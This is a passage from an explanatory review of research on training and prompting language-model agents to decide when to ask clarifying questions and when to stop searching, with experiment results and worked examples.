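| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
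| The same rule, enforced by software | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission made Qwen3 8B stop earlier, but often too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real result. The countdown made the three smaller models answer, mostly with their last action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16 actions, these models waited until the sixteenth to answer and made about twice as many searches, with no more success.

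Only Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the written rule, and each did so only partly. When the prompt stated a price for each search, Haiku answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

Some of these instructions still improved the results. With the countdown, Qwen2.5 7B averaged 33% correct across the six kinds of run, compared with 19% for the original prompt and 24% for the enforced rule. If searches are free, a developer may accept an agent that answers at the deadline, but a model that kept asking a person questions until it reached a limit would be exasperating.

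The models had a rule in the prompt and judged the evidence accurately, but most still didn't combine the two. The lack of a rule in the training objective therefore can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also doesn't show that next-token prediction caused the failure, because all these models had been through post-training as well.

Reasoning before each action didn't solve the problem. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 32B answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool always failed, up from 11%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before getting a real result 47% of the time.

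Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence without any addition to its prompt. The researchers hadn't saved all its judgements, so they compared runs in which the tool failed from the start with runs in which it failed from the third result on. Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer at the same step when the tool had failed from the start. This result was exploratory and came from 100 questions, with a margin of error from 5 to 18 points. Without the enforced rule, Sonnet 5 ran out of actions 45% of the time on the questions where the rule took effect when applied, while Haiku 4.5 nearly always did. Newer models may therefore need less help with stopping.

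### Rules outside the model

To enforce the rule, the software asked the model about each result and counted the useless ones. After five in a row, it removed every option except answering. This raised average success from 50% to 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 51% to 57% for Qwen3 32B. Sonnet 5 gained two points, which could be chance. Doubling the action limit didn't delay the answers, because the rule depended on the evidence, not the limit. The main results held up on 300 new questions and in a separate fact-checking test.

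The software needs a reasonably accurate signal of whether a result is useful. Counting the words a result shared with the question worked about as well as asking the model. For models that write out their reasoning, the software could also search that reasoning for signs that a result was useless, which avoided extra calls to the model.

The rule's limit of five failures is a weakness because Zhang and colleagues chose it for a tool that recovered after at most three failures or not at all. If the tool recovered only after five failures, the agent would give up just before the next search worked.

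A chat product could apply the same idea to clarifying questions, as CLAM did by having a program decide whether to ask. But a rule for questioning users also has to detect when the user has supplied enough information, which is harder than judging that a search result is irrelevant. For example, the probes that Kamiński and colleagues trained on single questions usually signalled too early that the user had supplied enough.

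## Can training teach a model when to ask and when to stop?

Training could teach a model to ask well-timed questions by default, whereas a prompt works only while it is present and a rule in the surrounding software works only where someone has built it. But developers first need examples or rewards that distinguish requests that need a clarifying question from those that don't, and raters who compare single replies are a poor source of these.

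### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang and colleagues let simulated users reply before anything judges the question. For each factual question in the training data, the method works as follows:

1. The dataset lists the answers that human annotators gave. The program creates one simulated user for each distinct answer.
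2. A model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question, and a model uses the reply to give a final answer.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share of users who wanted that answer.
5. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher score counts as preferred, and preference optimization trains the model towards it. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

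Suppose one simulated user means Nico Rosberg and the other means Keke.

| First response | User who means Nico | User who means Keke | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bahrain, 2006." | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| "Keke or Nico?" | Right | Right | 1.0 |
| "Do you want the date or the place?" | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| "Keke or Nico?", from a model that doesn't know Keke's debut | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |

A rater who saw only the first response might well prefer the date to the question "Keke or Nico?" Once the simulated users have replied, the label favours the question. If the model doesn't know when Keke debuted, the question and the direct answer tie, and the label goes back to the direct answer.

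This method tends to favour asking. Any improvement justifies a question, which amounts to setting c, the user's effort, to almost zero. It also weights every listed answer equally, so a reading that one person in a hundred intends can count as much as the obvious one.

The table shows how well the final answers matched what users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100 with no deduction for asking.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
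|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation training only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with outcome labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, imitation training only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, with outcome labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The labels clearly improved the questions but helped much less with the choice between asking and answering. The models that could choose asked about 56–61% of the time, close to the 60% of test questions that were ambiguous, but they often asked about the wrong ones. Their choices matched human labels of ambiguity about 54% of the time, compared with 51–52% for asking equally often but at random. Llama 2 was somewhat better at predicting which questions it could safely answer directly (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices).

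The labels may explain this. They mark a question as the better choice whenever the reply improves the answer, even if the request was clear and the model just didn't know the answer. Asking every time raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions from 25.4 to 38.3, although the users had nothing to clarify. Hints in the replies are a likely reason, because the simulated users, unlike real ones, knew the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating the answer.

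### Learning to stop from pairs of conversations

Zhang and colleagues' method allows at most one clarifying question, so it can't teach a model when to end a series of them. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model only to decide when to stop. One model questions a simulated patient, and after each reply the trained model chooses whether to continue or stop. When it chooses to stop, another model gives a diagnosis.

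This is an optimal stopping problem, in which a discount takes the place of a fixed price per question. The best policy maximises the average of

Σ_t γᵗ × 1{stop at t} × r(x, y_t)

Here x is the case, y_t is the diagnosis after t exchanges, and r is its score. The term 1{stop at t} equals 1 when the model stops at t and 0 otherwise, so only the final diagnosis counts. The discount γ is at most 1, and a lower value means each extra question reduces the reward more.

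Suppose γ is 0.95, and the chance of a right diagnosis is 30% after four exchanges, 80% after five and 82% after six. Stopping at these points is worth 0.24, 0.62 and 0.60, so the model should stop after five, even though a sixth would make a right diagnosis slightly more likely.

Liu and colleagues turned this into training data as follows:

1. They collected simulated conversations between doctors and patients about cases with known diagnoses.
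2. After every exchange, they had Llama 3.1 8B attempt the diagnosis 50 times and recorded how often it was right.
3. They looked for a single exchange that raised this success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They labelled the conversation up to and including that exchange "stop".
4. They had GPT-4o replace the last question with a different one, and repeated this until the success rate was below 30%. They labelled the altered conversation "continue".
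5. They had GPT-4o write a reason for each label, which the trained model learned to write before its decision.

In an invented example, a patient has chest pain that could have many causes. The doctor asks whether the pain comes with sudden, intense fear, and the patient says yes, which points to a panic attack. In an altered version, the doctor asks about the patient's diet instead. The two conversations are otherwise identical, but only the first contains enough information for a diagnosis.

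The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on 4,780 examples, including earlier points in the conversations where the right choice was to continue. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy in the ordinary way on the same number of examples, drawn from the conversations without regard to which exchanges were decisive.

With ordinary fine-tuning, the model's diagnoses were about as good as if it had always stopped after its average number of questions. CaRT did better and more often stopped exactly at the decisive exchange. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training had not covered. On those, the untrained model and the one with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

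CaRT also taught a model when to stop reasoning about mathematics problems. On AIME 2025, an American competition, the model trained with CaRT got more answers right with less text than the untrained model or one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The problems included all the information needed to solve them, so this result shows only indirectly that a model can learn when to stop asking questions.

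### The examples can supply the rule

CaRT's main version used the same next-token loss as other imitation training. The training examples, rather than the loss, indicated whether the information was sufficient.

The model with ordinary fine-tuning, trained without the pairs, became more likely to stop as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. Longer conversations usually contain more information, so counting exchanges is an easy way to predict the label. The search agents that answered with their last permitted action had a similar weakness.

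The two conversations in a CaRT pair are the same length, but one is labelled "stop" and the other "continue". A model that only counts exchanges must give "stop" the same probability in both, so its average loss on the two labels can't fall below 0.69, whereas a model that uses the last exchange can bring the loss close to zero. Minimising the next-token loss therefore pushes the model towards the rule its developers wanted. The small model that He and colleagues trained benefited from a similar contrast between ambiguous messages and clear ones that looked ambiguous.

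Someone still had to work out the stopping rule before the model could learn it. The labels required known diagnoses and 50 diagnostic attempts at every point in every conversation. "Enough information" also meant enough for Llama 3.1 8B, and a better diagnostician might need fewer facts.

The value of the written reasons is less certain. They improved the main results but made the model worse at telling the paired conversations apart. On 102 of these conversations, the untrained model made the right choice 56.7% of the time, CaRT without reasons 84.9%, and the full version 66.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the version without reasons had overfit to this kind of example. A probe on the models' activations gave some evidence that the reasons help, scoring 77% with them and 65% without, but it used only about 30 test conversations and the margins of error overlap.

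### Asking is easier to teach than answering afterwards

Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can be enough to teach a model when to ask, if the conversations contain good questions. *Clarification Is Not Enough* tested this on questions about company accounts. For example, a user asks for net sales in the category "cream and other", and the assistant has to ask which year.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Qwen2.5 7B, before → after |
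|---|---|---|
| Asked about ambiguous questions | 0.3% → 68.1% | 5.3% → 71.3% |
| Answered clear questions directly | 99.9% → 98.7% | 97.3% → 99.1% |
| Right final answer when it had asked about an ambiguous question | 0% → 28.4% | 0% → 18.0% |
| Right answer when it had answered a clear question directly | 31.9% → 38.0% | 23.5% → 35.7% |

Both models learned when to ask, but after asking they usually got the final answer wrong. The paper concludes that the main obstacle is understanding and using the user's reply.

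The results support this only in part. GPT-4o simulated the user, giving the missing information if the model's question matched the expected one and replying "irrelevant" otherwise. A model that asked about the wrong thing still counted as having chosen correctly to ask, but it then had little chance of answering correctly. Both models also got most of the clear questions wrong, so some of the errors probably came from reading tables and doing arithmetic.

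Extra training conversations written by GPT-4o helped a little. Llama's overall accuracy rose from 34% to 38% with one more exchange added to each training dialogue, and to 40% with nine. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of why the assistant asked or answered lowered accuracy to 25%.

Something similar happened with programming. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini to make programming tasks ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory and to write a suitable question for each. They then trained DeepSeek Coder 7B on nearly 30,000 of these examples, again with the next-token loss. The version that asked most often asked questions on 64% of faulty tasks, up from 24%. But after getting answers, it wrote a correct program for only 29% of the tasks, down from 42%. Its score on complete tasks held steady, so it had not lost its programming ability.

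Performance fell most on contradictory tasks, such as one where the instructions say to add 1 to each number in a list but the sample output adds 2. The original model asked about only 2% of these tasks and solved 67% of them, while the trained model asked about 49% and solved 36%. Evidently the original model could often guess what the programmer meant, although it may also have memorized the tasks, which come from a well-known benchmark. Wu and colleagues had trained the model to ask whenever a task was faulty, whether or not a question would improve the program.

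### Rewarding what the questions bring in

Reinforcement learning can reward a question for what it contributes to the result. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) applied it to requests for images in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They split descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid one to fifteen details from each, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite simulated a user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked.

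At the end, the assistant wrote the description from which another model would generate the image. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained:

reward = hidden details recovered / hidden details

The assistant, Qwen3 8B, attempted each request 32 times, and training compared every attempt with the average. If the average attempt recovered 40% of the details, one that recovered 60% became more likely and one that recovered 20% became less likely. A detail that the model could easily guess would appear in nearly every attempt and raise the average without giving any attempt an advantage, which directed the training towards useful questions.

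Training raised the share of hidden details the assistant recovered from 27.7% to 78.2% when it could ask one question for each detail. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

The model did not learn when to stop asking questions. During training, the software set the number of questions, so the model never practised deciding when to stop. When the researchers let it choose, it asked too few. They also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience at any point, and it too stopped too soon. Letting the model choose reduced the share of details recovered by 7–13 percentage points, depending on the version and the type of user.

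### A test with people

M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan beforehand. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to fifteen questions from the assistant, stopping whenever they wished. The final analysis covered 76 people and 456 rounds, half with the untrained assistant and half with the trained one.

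| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the image from the participant's first request with the image after the questions. Both gains are small, given that similarity is at most 1, perhaps because participants' first requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large, but the similarity scores don't show whether people would have noticed the difference.

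Participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, but they read and wrote about 37% more words because its questions were longer and drew longer answers. Counting only the questions would therefore overstate how much it reduced their effort. The rounds still took 18% less time. Part of that reduction may have come from less waiting, since the trained assistant produced about half as much text in total, including its hidden reasoning.

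This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions. But the participants decided when to stop, so it isn't evidence that the model learned to make that decision. They also had the photograph in front of them throughout, and someone who is still working out what they want might find the questions harder to answer.

The simulated users didn't predict how long real people would continue. Participants stopped earlier with the better assistant, although the researchers had assumed that patience runs out as questions accumulate, regardless of the assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. If so, a realistic simulated user would have to track what information the assistant still lacks.

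### Which questions should get the credit?

A reward for the final result doesn't show which questions helped. Suppose a model asks three questions, of which only the second is useful, and then succeeds. If the reward applies to the whole conversation, training makes all three questions more likely.

*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a way to score each reply by its likely consequences. A program simulates several ways the conversation could continue and averages their scores:

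reward(reply) = average over simulated continuations of R(conversation, user's goal)

If three simulated continuations after a question score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the question's reward is their average, 0.7. If the continuations after a direct answer score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the answer's reward is 0.5, so training makes the model more likely to ask. According to M R and colleagues, the conversation score covers efficiency and engagement as well as task success, so a pointless question can lower it. The method depends on whether the simulated continuations resemble what real users would say.

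Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, rewarded each question as soon as the user replied, so they didn't have to simulate future turns. They used writing tasks from 25 professional fields and hid the recommended procedure and the required format. A question earned 1 point if answering it required any of the hidden information, and 0 otherwise. After up to five questions, GPT-4o wrote the document, and a model judged it against a checklist.

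The documents met 65% of the requirements on average when the trained Qwen2.5 7B asked the questions, up from 50% with the same model before training. Imitation training on synthetic conversations lowered the score to 46%. Good examples were evidently harder to write for these open-ended tasks than for questions about company accounts.

Three annotators also compared the trained model's questions with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's in 62% of comparisons and o3-mini's in 20%. However, they judged how well the questions would inspire a brainstorming session, which is different from how well they would obtain a missing fact.

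The reward gives a model no reason to stop before the limit, because each question that touches on hidden information earns a point and questions carry no penalty. The formula doesn't exclude information the user has already revealed, so a repeated question could earn the point again. This kind of reward is suitable for teaching a model what to ask, but a developer who used it alone could easily produce a model that asks too much.

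*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes separate rewards for asking good questions and for knowing when to ask. A fixed copy of a model grades the questions, because the standard would shift during training if the model being trained graded its own. The reward for knowing when to ask comes at the end of the conversation. The paper reports no over-asking on kinds of single-turn questions that were absent from training.

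*When and What to Ask* (2026) similarly gives the model credit for specific missing points, taken from a checklist. The simulated user reveals a point only when the model asks for it. The paper reports more accurate answers and better clarifying questions.

### Using disagreement as a label

All these methods need someone to know the right answer or the missing facts. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, instead used disagreement among five language models as a sign that a request is unclear. The models answer the same request, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. If p_i is the share of answers in group i, the uncertainty is the entropy:

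E = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

If all five models give Nico's debut, E is 0. If four give Nico's and one gives Keke's, E is 0.50. The method marks a request as unclear when E is at least 0.45, so one differing answer is enough. A reasoning model separately checks whether the request lacks something essential. If the two results conflict, another model decides between them.

To choose a question, the program generates three candidates with simulated replies and has the five models answer again. It keeps the question that reduces E the most. If the question is "Keke or Nico?" and the reply is "Keke", all five models should agree, so E would fall from 0.50 to 0. Asking "Do you want the date or the place?" would leave E at 0.50, because the models would still disagree about the driver.

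Disagreement is an imperfect signal of ambiguity, because models can also disagree when some of them don't know the answer. Checking for disagreement, like rephrasing a question several times, misses an ambiguity if every answer rests on the same assumption. It can also favour questions that reduce uncertainty without helping the user.

Yang and colleagues trained a single model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 examples made this way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The finished model decides without consulting the other five. The table shows how often several models correctly judged whether a request needed a clarifying question. ClariLM is an earlier method that used about 120,000 examples, and IN3 is a collection of vague instructions with its own training data.

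| Model | ClariLM's test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no special training | 55.7% | 82.9% | 53.1% |
| Imitation training with disagreement labels only | 74.6% | 79.6% | 48.6% |
| Imitation training on IN3's examples | 74.4% | 89.8% | 56.0% |
| ClariLM | 81.3% | 89.7% | 64.2% |
| CLAIM | 81.9% | 87.0% | 65.2% |

CLAIM roughly matched ClariLM with a twelfth as many examples. Training on disagreement alone worked less well than the full procedure, and on CLAMBER the resulting model did slightly worse than one with no special training. Even the best model on CLAMBER was wrong about a third of the time.

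### New subjects and a different mix of requests

Training on one kind of request doesn't always prepare a model for another. The model trained on IN3's examples scored best on IN3 but trailed CLAIM by 7 to 9 percentage points on the other two tests. CaRT's advantage shrank on skin conditions. Some of the skill can carry over, though. The model that He and colleagues trained kept most of its accuracy in banking and telecommunications, and the agents that Trinh and colleagues trained on database tasks improved at coding. The image study and the study of company accounts each covered only one subject.

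Transfer also depends on how often requests are incomplete. The IN3 scores imply that 95 of its 108 test requests needed a question, so a program that always asked would have scored 88%, slightly better than CLAIM. They also imply that CLAIM asked about 87 of the 95 incomplete requests and 6 of the 13 clear ones. If it asked at the same rates where only one request in ten was incomplete, it would make the right choice about 58% of the time, and most of its questions would be unnecessary. Thirteen clear requests are too few for a reliable estimate, but a model can score high on a test like IN3 even if it asks too often.

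A developer can reduce this risk by including many clear requests in the training data, especially ones that resemble incomplete requests. The study of company accounts shows that this can work, since its training conversations included both clear and incomplete requests and its models seldom asked for clarification of the clear ones.
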